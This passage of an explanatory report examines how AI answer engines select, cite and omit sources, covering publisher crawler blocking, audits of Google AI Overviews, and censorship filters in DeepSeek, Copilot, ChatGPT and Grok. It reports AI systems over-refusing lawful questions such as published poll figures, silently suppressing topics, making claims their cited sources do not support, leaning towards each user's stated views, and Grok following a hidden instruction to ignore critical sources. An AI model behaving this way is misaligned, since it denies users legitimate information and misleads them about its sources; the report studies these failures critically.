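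Perplexity still sent sites that blocked it about half the visits it would otherwise have sent. The data don't show why. A site counted as blocking if it refused just one of Perplexity's two declared crawlers, so the other may still have been able to read it. Perplexity may also have kept links it had collected earlier, and any undeclared crawlers would have had the same effect.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the lost visits went to similar sites. For each site, they calculated the share of similar sites that had already blocked Perplexity, weighted by size, and checked whether the site gained visits as that share rose. When the share of blockers among sites of the same size rose by ten percentage points, a site's traffic from Perplexity rose by about 52%. The same increase among sites with similar accuracy ratings added 17%, and among sites with a similar slant only 4%. By the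 study's coefficients, traffic roughly doubled for the largest fifth of sites, rose by about 13% for the middle fifth and fell for the smallest fifth.

The evidence for this result is weaker than for the estimate for the blocking sites themselves. Each size group contains about 1,600 sites, so in any month all the sites in a group, apart from a few very large ones, have nearly the same share of blockers around them. The calculation therefore compares a handful of groups over time. The numbers would look much the same if Perplexity's growth favoured large sites and large sites also blocked most. The researchers randomly shuffled the sites' characteristics 100 times and got effects around zero, but shuffling breaks up the size groups, so it can't rule out this explanation.

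Blocking also can't account for most of Perplexity's concentration. Its HHI for actual visits rose from about 260 at the start to about 590 at the end of 2025, while the HHI of the sites open to it increased only modestly. How Perplexity picks its sources, or what its users ask and click, did more to concentrate its visits than publishers' blocking did. The study counts visits, so it can't show how often an engine used a site's reporting without anyone clicking.

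### Why publishers refuse

Publishers are gatekeepers too, because they decide what answer engines can read before the engines decide what to show. They restrict access mainly because of money. Search engines used to copy pages and send back readers, who could bring in advertising and subscription revenue. According to Cloudflare's figures from mid-2026, AI companies' crawlers make between 118 and nearly 50,000 visits for every reader they send. Cloudflare also estimates that more than half of the visits from well-behaved bots go to pages that haven't changed, which publishers still pay to serve.

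Publishers can also refuse access to strengthen their bargaining position. OpenAI pays some content owners, including the Associated Press, but Zhu notes that most access remains unpaid, and an AI company has less reason to pay for pages it can already take. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and terms of current deals will be hard to change once they become normal. Some publishers have sued over unlicensed copying, which gives them a reason to close their pages to the defendant. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Dow Jones sued Perplexity in October 2024.

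Blocking AI crawlers can still reduce a publisher's traffic. Zhao and Berman's *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that roughly 75% of the publishers in its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Those that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers cost news publishers 7% of traffic, study finds*. Another estimate from the same research puts the loss at 23.1% of monthly visits, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The sample covered 30 leading publishers, which have readers who come to them directly. A vet with a blog has few such readers and no prospect of a licensing deal, and so has much less to gain from a block.

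A newspaper can reverse its decision to block an answer engine, but its readers have no say in that decision. If only that newspaper has investigated a scandal, someone who asks the engine about it may get an answer based on weaker sources. The engine could name the publishers that block it, much as Google links to archived copyright notices in place of missing results.

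## Which questions get an AI answer and which sources it cites

Google doesn't publish its criteria for showing an AI Overview, and companies rarely explain why an answer cites one page rather than another. Researchers have to infer this by sending an engine thousands of queries and recording the responses. Publishers' restrictions are easier to check, because anyone can read a site's robots.txt file and see which answer engines the publisher disallows.

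### How an audit works

An audit needs a fixed list of queries. If researchers only compared what people saw in 2024 and 2025, a change could come from Google or from people asking different things. Sending the same list both years rules out the second explanation, but the results then depend heavily on which queries are on it, as the figures below show.

Many audits send their queries through SerpApi, a commercial service that fetches Google's result pages and returns them as data. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) checked whether SerpApi's results match what a person would see by running 100 queries at the same moment through SerpApi and in a signed-in Chrome browser. The sources in the two sets of AI Overviews were as similar to each other as those in two SerpApi runs.

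Researchers also need a baseline, meaning something to compare the answers with. The usual choice is the ordinary results for the same query. Suppose someone asks whether a weedkiller is safe for dogs. The ordinary results list ten pages, the AI Overview cites eight, and three pages are on both lists. The most common measure of overlap, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared pages by the number of different pages on the two lists together:

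J = 3 / (10 + 8 − 3) = 3 / 15 = 0.2

Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. They tend to be lower than people expect. Here the score is 0.2, although three of the overview's eight sources (38%) are also in the ordinary results.

A low score is hard to interpret without knowing how much an engine's results vary between runs. When Grossman and colleagues ran queries twice at the same time, the score between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

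Researchers judge the quality of the sources using ratings from organisations such as Media Bias/Fact Check, which grade whole websites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings. Reuters gets 1.0, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Most websites have no rating. In the largest audit so far, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), only about a fifth of the sites had one. The vet's blog would almost certainly be unrated, so we can learn very little about pages like it from findings about "credible" sources.

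### Which questions get an answer

Aral and colleagues sent about 11,400 English queries to Google in autumn 2024, as if from each of the seven countries that then had AI Overviews. In 2025 they repeated the queries as if from 243 countries. The two rounds returned 2.8 million results. Searches set to the United States got an overview 42% of the time in 2024 and 67% in 2025. Xu and colleagues searched from a server in Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an overview for only 13.7% of 55,393 searches.

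Google had not cut back on AI answers between the two studies. Two-thirds of Aral and colleagues' queries were questions, because most came from public collections of questions that people had typed into Google, Bing or Quora. Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, which lists searches that are suddenly popular. Half of these queries were about sport, and fewer than 8% were questions.

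In Xu and colleagues' data, 64.7% of questions got an overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. If two-thirds of their searches had been questions, as in the other audit, their overall rate would have been about 46% (0.665 × 64.7 + 0.335 × 9.5). The share of questions therefore explains more than half of the gap between the two audits' rates, 13.7% and 67%. Much of the rest is probably due to freshness, because trending searches tend to concern events a few hours or days old. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on 4.8% of queries that had begun trending in the past five days and on 12.7% of older ones.

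Two audits from the second half of 2026 found AI overviews for almost every query they tested. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used 500 queries that people had typed into Bing. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions from a benchmark for medical chatbots, half of them longer than 30 words.

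| Audit | Queries sent to Google | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Trending topics | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Sample of ordinary searches | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Aral and colleagues | Mostly questions, United States | August–September 2025 | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | September 2026 | 96.4% |
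| Li and colleagues | Ordinary searches, in English | June–July 2026 | 97.0% |

These rates mean little without the list of queries used to measure them. The 41% that Agarwal and Sen recorded in early 2026 is probably closer to what an American at a desktop computer sees, because their participants typed whatever they liked.

The same caution applies to politics. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 7.5% of political searches and took this low rate as a sign of undisclosed editorial discretion. Google does say it holds overviews back on sensitive and fast-changing topics. But the rate was nearly the same for climate searches (7.4%), which were largely about the weather, and lower for beauty and fashion searches (3.5%). The paper also doesn't compare politics with other subjects using only searches phrased as questions, so the low rate may only show that people search for political news by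 typing names rather than questions.

Grossman and colleagues asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up from the last election, was known for, and got an AI overview 93.8% of the time. Overviews also appeared often for debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat to slow global warming, and 33.4% of those overviews opened by agreeing or disagreeing.

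AI answer engines have a decent reason to hold back on breaking news. On the day of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner before the fight had started. The AI overview named Paul and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, supported this.

Whether users see an AI answer also depends on their country. Overviews had spread from seven countries to 229 by late 2025, but Aral and colleagues never saw one in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba, and saw them on only 7.4% of searches from Iceland. Li and colleagues also sent their queries in Chinese and English to Baidu, the Chinese search engine, which gave an AI answer to 82% of the Chinese versions and 4% of the English ones. Li and colleagues searched from Milan, so people in China may see something different.

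### The Covid change

Aral and colleagues' audit covered seven countries that had overviews in 2024. In those countries, about 1% of searches that mentioned Covid or coronavirus got an overview in 2024, compared with 66% in 2025. Overviews became more common for every kind of query, but no other topic had nearly as large an increase. The rate for other health queries rose from 51% to roughly 72%.

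Only 74 of the queries were about Covid, which makes 518 searches a year across seven countries. About six of those searches got an overview in 2024 and about 340 did in 2025, a change far too big to be chance. The near-zero rate for Covid in 2024, compared with 51% for other health questions, suggests that Google deliberately restricted overviews on Covid and later removed or loosened the restriction.

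Aral and colleagues give a political explanation for the rise in Google's AI answers about Covid. In their account, the Biden administration pressed platforms to rein in Covid misinformation, and the Supreme Court largely upheld its right to do so in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). On the first day of his second term, President Trump reversed the policy with an executive order against federal censorship, and exposure to AI answers about Covid then jumped "almost overnight".

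This is an inference from the order of events, and parts of it are weak. The Supreme Court held that the states and social media users who sued lacked standing, meaning that they hadn't shown an injury the court could trace to the officials and remedy. It left open whether the pressure was lawful, so it didn't uphold the policy. The data also can't show an overnight change, because the first snapshot dates from October and November 2024 and the next from August and September 2025. Google could have lifted the restriction in any month between.

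Other explanations fit the data equally well. Covid was less of a fast-moving emergency by 2025, and Google may have trusted a newer model with medical questions. Weekly data from around January 2025 would help distinguish between these explanations. If the political account is right, the 2024 restriction was a precaution taken under pressure, which is close to collateral censorship. It was a mild form, because people who searched for Covid still got the ordinary list of links.

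Removing the restriction may have harmed users more. In 2025, only half of the Covid overviews showed any references that people could check, compared with 92% of overviews on other subjects.

### How far the sources overlap

Google builds its overviews from the same index as its ordinary results, but their sources differ considerably. Across 7,439 queries, Grossman and colleagues found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18 between the two lists. For comparison, two lists of nine pages that share three would score 0.2. Gemini's sources scored 0.16 against the ordinary results and 0.11 against the overviews, although Google makes all three. Chance doesn't explain scores this low, because overviews scored 0.66 against themselves.

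Xu and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that 70% of the websites cited in overviews also appeared on the first page of results. Most of the difference comes from the way they counted. They matched websites, so two different YouTube videos counted as a match, while Grossman and colleagues required the same page. They also compared the overview with everything on the first page, which had about 32 links on average, including videos and social media posts. The overlap fell to 31.5% when they used only the top five results. Finally, they measured the share of the overview's sources that appeared in the results, which is always at least as high as the Jaccard score.

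Agnoli and colleagues found that the AI overview cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary search results for their health questions. A searcher who read all five would therefore have seen, on average, more than two pages that the overview didn't cite. Overviews that cited any pages cited about eight each, so they had room for all five.

OpenAI's search overlaps with Google's ordinary results far less than Google's AI overviews do. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 questions from an old collection of Google searches to several systems and compared the 100 websites that each cited most. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search had 40 websites in common with Google's ordinary results (a Jaccard similarity of 0.25), while Google's overviews had about 81.

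GPT-4o-mini took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for Google's overviews. It took only 0.1% from social media and forums, compared with 8.5% for Google's overviews. Perplexity, which Huang and colleagues ran with a model from xAI, also cited almost no forums. GPT-4o-mini is a small model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, and the researchers used it through the API, so its figures describe ChatGPT's current search only loosely.

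Baidu and Google cite few of the same websites in their Chinese answers. Li and colleagues found 3,183 websites cited by at least one of the engines and 103 cited by both, a Jaccard similarity of 0.03. This score overstates the difference somewhat because Baidu cited only 443 websites and Google 2,843, so the score would have been 0.16 even if Google had cited every website Baidu did. About 23% of Baidu's websites also appeared in Google's answers.

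Baidu cited its own services most often, including its encyclopedia and its question-and-answer site. The paper reports that the top one received 27.1% of all citations. That can't be right if the researchers counted each website once per answer, as they say they did, because even a website cited in all 410 answers would then have at most 7% of the citations. They probably counted repeated links. The broader finding that Baidu mostly links to its own services doesn't depend on this figure.

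The answers were more alike than their sources. On a scale where 1 is identical meaning, Google's and Baidu's Chinese answers to the same question had a median similarity of 0.81. If two engines give similar answers from different pages, a missing source matters less. But such a score can miss differences in detail, since two paragraphs about lawn weeds would score high even if only one mentioned dogs.

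### Whether the sources are better or worse

Aral and colleagues found that AI overviews link to fewer highly credible websites and more doubtful ones than ordinary results do. Xu and colleagues found the opposite, with an average credibility score of 0.732 for the overviews' sources and 0.611 for the links on the first page. They suggest that their finer scale explains the disagreement. This is doubtful because, in their appendix, overviews still scored higher when they switched to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which Aral and colleagues had used.

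A more likely reason is the first page itself. Half of the links on it went to platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and YouTube, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. Most of those platforms have low scores, and many of their links sit far down the page. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer and fewer of the ordinary links:

| Ordinary links counted | Average score, ordinary links | Average score, AI Overview sources |
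|---|---|---|
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |
| Top ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Top five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| Top three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| Top one | 0.777 | 0.740 |

The overviews' figures barely change from row to row, but ordinary search goes from clearly worse in the upper rows to slightly better in the lower ones. The lower rows seem to give a fairer picture of what people read, because Agarwal and Sen saw few clicks below the third result.

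The studies also grouped credibility ratings differently, which exaggerates their disagreement. Aral and colleagues merged Media Bias/Fact Check's "medium" and "low" classes into a single low-credibility group, while Grossman and colleagues kept them apart for their questions about politicians. Medium and low together made up 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews and 10.6% in ordinary results, but sites rated low made up only 0.5% and 0.2%. Gemini did somewhat worse, with 15.0% in the two classes together.

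Agnoli and colleagues graded individual pages instead of using ratings of whole websites, checking, for example, whether a page named a qualified author, gave its date and disclosed its funding. The overviews' sources scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria, but the differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and the ordinary results more on hospitals and government health services.

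Zhou and colleagues measured traffic instead of links and found that visits from AI services went to more accurate news outlets than visits from search. This differs from Aral and colleagues' result, but both can be true because a count of visits leaves out links that nobody clicks, which an audit of links includes. Zhou and colleagues also studied chatbots more than overviews, and they covered only news and media sites.

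The evidence on small websites also conflicts. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cite the thousand most visited websites more often than ordinary results do, and rarely visited ones less often. Grossman and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction, with the top thousand supplying 36.5% of the overviews' sources and 37.8% of the ordinary results. The gap was much wider for the first source listed, where the top thousand supplied 40.0% in overviews and 52.7% in ordinary results. The two teams used different popularity rankings, and Aral and colleagues searched from 243 countries while Grossman and colleagues searched mainly from New Jersey. Either difference could explain the conflict. It is too early to conclude that AI Overviews put small sites at a disadvantage in general.

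Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined more than 366,000 citations that models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google gave to real users in spring 2025. Only 9% were to news outlets, and those leaned left politically. Aral and colleagues report that overviews cite more right-leaning and centrist sources than Google's ordinary results do. Earlier studies found that the ordinary results also lean left, so both findings could be true.

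Users don't appear to prefer answers that cite better sources. The people in Yang's data saw two answers to each question and picked the one they thought was better. In 1,534 choices, neither the quality nor the slant of the cited news outlets had a measurable effect on which answer they picked.

### What the citations don't show

All of these audits treat citations as a record of where an answer came from, but that record is incomplete. Engines retrieve many more pages than they cite, as Jiang and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

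A system's attribution gap is the number of relevant pages it opens minus the number it cites. The arena behind Yang's data also released logs of the pages that some models opened. Perplexity's models opened a median of ten pages per answer and left a median of five uncited. Google's Gemini models cited nothing in 92% of their answers. OpenAI's models appeared to cite nearly every page they opened, but about 7% of the links they gave were missing from their own logs. OpenAI had probably trimmed the logs, in which case its small gap reflects what the company disclosed more than what its models read.

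An engine can also cite a page but barely use it. Huang and colleagues broke 1,100 answers from each system into single statements and estimated how far each cited page supported them. In Google's overviews, forum and social media pages supported the text 22 percentage points less than the average source cited beside them. The shortfall was 14 points for pages with a negative tone and 18 points for pages of fewer than 200 words. OpenAI's model cited too few forums for a similar test of them.

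The vet's post has two of these disadvantages, because it is short and gives bad news. But the effect of length comes partly from how the researchers measured it. They split every page into passages of about 100 words and used the best match, which gives a long page more chances to match. When they averaged the passages instead, the shortfall for short pages nearly disappeared. Many forum posts are short, so the same method may have affected the result for forums. These tests also don't show whether a page deserved more weight.

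Answers also sometimes include claims that aren't in any of their sources. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 statements from overviews against the cited pages and found 11.0% unsupported, though the true figure may be as low as about 5% because they couldn't read social media pages. They label most of the unsupported statements "omitted", meaning that the statements aren't in the sources, which is almost the opposite of how this report uses "omission".

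Agnoli and colleagues found far more unsupported text in answers to health questions. After correcting for their software's mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Their questions were longer and harder, and their checking software was stricter than their own human readers even before the correction. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well against doctors' standards as those that cited sources. The model may have written much of the answer from its training and attached the links afterwards, though the researchers couldn't test this. If so, adding or removing a cited page might not change the answer.

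### When "omission" is a fair word

Every AI answer leaves out nearly all of the web, so an audit needs a standard for which pages the answer should have included before it can count a missing page as an omission. Audits mostly use Google's ordinary results, because they are available for every query. By that standard, AI overviews omit more than half of the top five pages for health questions.

Ordinary search results are also a selection, and different search engines select very different pages. Grossman and colleagues compared results using a measure that works like Jaccard similarity but gives more weight to the top of the list, so a higher score means more overlap. Google's ordinary results scored 0.14 against Bing's and 0.23 against Google's own AI Overviews. Bing therefore omits more of Google's pages than the AI Overviews do, and few people would call that censorship. Search engines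 have also delisted lawful pages, so an overview could match the ordinary results perfectly and still lack a page that someone had removed with a false copyright notice.

A second baseline is the engine's own behaviour over many runs, which helps to separate chance omissions from steady ones. Small changes in wording add to the variation. When Grossman and colleagues changed "what is" to "what's", or "United States" to "U.S.", the similarity of the overviews' sources fell by 29% compared with two runs of the same query. Repeated runs can't reveal a page that the engine never uses, because its answers can omit the same material every time and still be consistent.

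The third possibility is to ask people who know the subject. Agnoli and colleagues used health questions that came with doctors' lists of what a good answer should contain and avoid. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, grade each overview against these lists. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs a patient needs. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for omissions and only 11% for errors.

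These are the best figures so far on what AI answers leave out, and they don't depend on Google's rankings. They probably make the overviews look worse than they are, because the doctors wrote their lists for chatbots, whose answers are longer than the average 283-word overview, and longer overviews scored slightly higher. The overviews did much better at sending people to emergency care, doing so appropriately in 94.9% of the cases that called for it.

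The lists cover facts, which suits the reader better than a count of pages. A dog owner needs the warning and doesn't much care whether it comes from the vet's blog or from a university, though the source may matter a great deal to the vet.

An answer may also lack a fact because no open page contained it, or because the only publisher that reported it had blocked the crawler. Agnoli and colleagues didn't check whether the missing advice was in the pages the engine could have read, and they collected each overview once. So their scores show that the answers were incomplete, but not whether Google's system left out advice that was available to it.

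A stricter audit could settle that for a case like the weedkiller. A veterinary toxicologist would write down what an answer about the product should tell a dog owner. The researchers would then confirm that Google's index holds a lawful page with the warning and that the site's settings let Google use it in AI features. They would ask the question twenty times, in several wordings. If no answer mentioned the risk to dogs, it would be fair to call that an omission, whichever page the warning came from. Finding out why would take further tests or the company's records.

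## Refusals and silent omissions in AI answers

Companies deliberately keep some information out of AI answers by choosing which pages the model learns from, giving it instructions about sources, or setting up a program that blocks certain questions. Researchers can count refusals fairly easily because users see them. Silent omissions are harder to detect, and the tests for them can mislead.

### Where companies filter

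Filtering can begin with the choice of training data, before a model exists. The Latvian company Tilde excluded websites under EU sanctions from the training data for its open model, in every language, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The excluded sites include the Pravda network, which publishes Russian propaganda in bulk. Excluding all state media can remove a large share of the text available in a small language. In Uyghur, state media supply up to 17.8% of web text, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

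Training on censored text can also make models avoid subjects, even if their developers didn't intend it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when people asked in the simplified characters used on the mainland, but not when they asked in traditional characters.

In a later stage of training, people rank a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The rankers follow company rules on political questions, and what the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Chinese developers embed political censorship in the weights, so an answer engine built on a downloaded copy of such a model may be censored too.

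A company can steer a running model with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before every conversation and that users normally don't see. Changing the prompt takes minutes and no retraining. An engine that searches the web can also have a blocklist of sites it never opens or cites.

The company can also add a separate filter that checks the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the research institute AllenAI all offer such filters, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tests four of them on slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed for its own use. Meta's filter uses a published definition of hate speech that shouldn't cover such use. The matching category in AllenAI's filter has no definition, so nobody can check whether a particular block followed the rules.

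Companies disclose only some of these steps, so an outsider usually can't tell which of them produced an answer, as Timoneda notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). Refusals give a clue that silent omissions don't. An error, or the same preset sentence in reply to many different questions, suggests a separate filter, while a refusal worded differently each time suggests training.

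### Fourteen models on 2,371 political figures

Noels and colleagues used these clues in a study of 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia. They asked each model to "Tell me about" 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and soldiers, in as many of the six official UN languages as the model supported. About 5,200 of the 156,486 answers (3.3%) were refusals. The researchers excluded another 8.8% that described the wrong person or were otherwise unreliable.

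Several models refused most often when asked about people from the country where they were developed. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia and when asked in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China. DeepSeek refused to answer a question about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

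Google's Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. It refused far more often with Google's default safety filters on than with the optional ones off. The filters probably explain most of that gap, but the two tests used different versions of Gemini, which may also have contributed.

Not every refusal is censorship. Some models said only that they didn't know the person, which may have been true. The 3.3% is also of little use for judging any one country, since it averages over thousands of people whom no government or company has a reason to hide.

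Noels and colleagues identified silent omissions by comparing different models' descriptions of the same person. A separate language model checked whether each description mentioned good deeds by the person, or accusations against them, in three areas: international crimes, human rights and the UN's development goals. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid answer mentioned a point, leaving it out counted as an omission. For example, at least one point about international crimes met this threshold for 310 people born in developed countries outside the United States. GPT-4o left out such a point for 9% of them, or about 28 people.

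This test can miss the most important omissions. When all 14 models answer, at least 12 must mention a point to reach the 80% needed for consensus. If the three Chinese models all leave out a massacre and the other 11 mention it, the share is 79%, so there is no consensus and the test records no omission. Nine of the 14 models came from American, French or Israeli companies, so a point also needed support from at least three of the five Russian and Chinese models. The models reached consensus on crimes for only 9 of the 57 people born in China (16%), compared with 102 of the 408 born elsewhere in Asia (25%).

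Noels and colleagues worry that, because most of the panel is Western, a non-Western model may appear to omit things when it is only emphasizing different ones. The panel also includes two versions of Gemini and two of Meta's Llama, and versions of the same model probably agree with each other more than unrelated models would.

Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan had the highest omission rates, but they also gave shorter answers, which leave more out whatever the company's policy. Omissions are also judged only against what most models say. A model that left out a false accusation would be counted as omitting something if most models repeated it, while leaving out a true warning that only one veterinarian has published would never count as an omission.

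Even so, the study shows why refusal rates aren't enough. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but left out a lot about them, so an audit that counted only refusals would have made it look like one of the more open Chinese models.

### Inside DeepSeek's answers

Omissions are easier to detect in DeepSeek's R1 model because it returns its reasoning along with its answer. If a subject appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model could discuss it but left it out. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used this method in early 2025, asking the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had censored.

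DeepSeek blocked 12 topics (1.9%), four with an error message and eight with an empty reply. In another 72 cases (11.1%), six times as many, the answer contained none of the key words from the question, although the reasoning did. This suppression was most common for questions about politics, the legal system and history, and for particular events rather than general issues. None appeared for science and technology or for the environment.

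Some of those 72 answers may have discussed the topic in other words. The test probably misses more failures than it wrongly flags, though, since an answer passes if it repeats a key word and then says nothing of substance. The comparison group was also small. None of its 20 harmless topics, such as the Maui wildfires, produced a block or an off-topic answer. But if 11% of harmless questions also went wrong by accident, a sample of 20 would still show no failures about one time in ten.

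Qiu and colleagues then had another DeepSeek model write answers from R1's reasoning and compared them with R1's own. For 52 of the 286 topics about events, the Chinese word for "transparency" appeared only in the other model's answer. This is weaker evidence, since two models will choose different words even without censorship, and the study didn't measure how much they normally differ.

R1 is an old model by now, and the tests went through DeepSeek's programming interface, so the consumer app may behave differently.

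### Microsoft's election filter

In May 2024, Microsoft added a filter to its chatbot Copilot after researchers and the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* showed that people could use the chatbot to produce election propaganda. When the filter blocked a request, Copilot replied that it couldn't respond to the topic and suggested Bing's search results instead.

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested Copilot with 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the 2024 European Parliament election and half about that year's American presidential election. They sent each question twice in each of ten languages. Copilot blocked 93% of the European questions and 96% of the American ones in English. It blocked 23% of the European questions in Greek and 20% of the American ones in German.

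Key words also made a difference. Otherwise identical questions in Dutch were blocked 74% of the time when their key words were about the American election and 39% of the time when they were about the European one. Dutch voters were therefore more likely to get an AI answer about their own election.

Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues repeated 50 of the questions in four languages. Copilot blocked only about 30% of them in each language, down from 90% in English. The filter had become more consistent across languages but much weaker, which the researchers discovered only because they repeated the test.

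In a smaller manual test, Gemini answered only 2% of election questions, while ChatGPT blocked very few. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) cites a March 2024 Guardian report that Google had restricted Gemini's answers about that year's elections.

Filters like these also block lawful, useful questions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) describes asking several models what share of Americans viewed Kamala Harris favourably, a figure pollsters publish every week. Claude 3 Haiku often replied that it avoided "partisan predictions", although the question did not ask for a prediction. The researchers suspect these refusals came from deliberate safeguards, since AI companies were openly cautious about election misinformation that year.

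Refusals can depend on language even when the subject is the same. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

### Audits of current models

Companies have since replaced all of these models. Two audits from 2026 cover newer ones, though neither repeats the earlier tests.

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. The imaginary user first revealed a political view in small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered everyone and leaned towards each user's view. Google's open model, Gemma 4, took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and Grok moved towards conservatives' views but not liberals'.

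These results aren't comparable to the 3.3% refusal rate that Noels and colleagues found, because Timoneda counts an answer that lays out both sides without choosing one as a refusal. This report counts it as an answer, since someone who wants to know the arguments about abortion gets them. The study is still relevant here, as it shows that an engine can give two people different answers to the same question because of something they said earlier, and neither can see the other's answer.

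Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages on where German and Dutch parties stand, and asked each model to explain a party's position. In the German test, the models scored 97% on a combined measure of accuracy, neutrality and suitable confidence when the passages were clear. The score fell to 86% when the researchers removed the relevant passage, and to 80% when two passages contradicted each other.

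The models still toned down strong party language, so their answers gave readers a party's position but left out how forcefully the party holds it. GPT-5.4 did this most, especially when the researchers put one party's name on an opposing party's position. In that case, its score for keeping the original tone fell by 17 percentage points, compared with nine for Claude.

The drop in score after removing a passage suggests how filtering sources can lead to silent omissions. If a blocklist keeps an engine from opening the one relevant page, an honest answer would say that information is missing. The model may instead fill in the information from its training and sound just as sure. Because the score combines several faults, it doesn't show how often that happened.

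These tests would all have missed the next case, a filter that worked only in ChatGPT's consumer app. Most audits use the programming interface, which is cheaper and easier to automate.

### Names that ended a conversation

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT gave an error and ended the chat if the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media, a technology news site, found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. Others reported the same for Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), a fixed filter on the output caused the errors, and OpenAI's interface for developers didn't have the filter.

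The filter was probably meant to block false statements about people, judging by the oldest known case. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed the bribery as a whistleblower. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and by the middle of that year ChatGPT was failing when his name came up. The filter blocked the false claim, but it also kept users from learning that he was the whistleblower.

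Turley had also found false claims about himself in ChatGPT's answers, including a sexual harassment allegation sourced to an invented newspaper article. He told The New York Times (*Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*) that people in his position were first falsely named and then "effectively erased". But complaints don't explain every name on the list. Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and the name of Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, caused no errors when Ars Technica tried it.

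A filter that matches names can't distinguish between people who share a name. Hundreds or thousands of people are probably called David Mayer, and a teacher with a student of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and the company lifted the block within days. The other names still caused errors when the Times published its report.

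The filter could also hide web pages. Ars Technica warned that ChatGPT probably couldn't discuss the Ars article about the names, and that someone could keep ChatGPT from processing a website by adding one of the names to it. If the vet's blog allowed comments, the weedkiller's maker could have posted "Brian Hood" under the warning about dogs. The vet would see nothing wrong, because the page would still load normally for human visitors.

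Here OpenAI gained almost nothing from mentioning any one person and faced a possible defamation claim if it got the facts wrong. By the inequality given earlier, it was better off blocking the name. The block also removed some accurate reporting by other people, so the case fits this report's definition of collateral censorship well.

### Grok's instruction and Google's missing overviews

Outsiders rarely see the instructions that make a chatbot omit sources, but they did with Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users who looked at Grok's reasoning found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without approval and the company had removed it.

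The instruction didn't make Grok refuse anything. It could still search, write a full answer about misinformation and cite any sources except those that criticised those two people. A user comparing the answer with its links would have found nothing wrong. The instruction came to light because Grok would show its reasoning and repeat its instructions, which a company can prevent. If Babuschkin's account is accurate, one employee could change what millions of people were told without anyone else checking.

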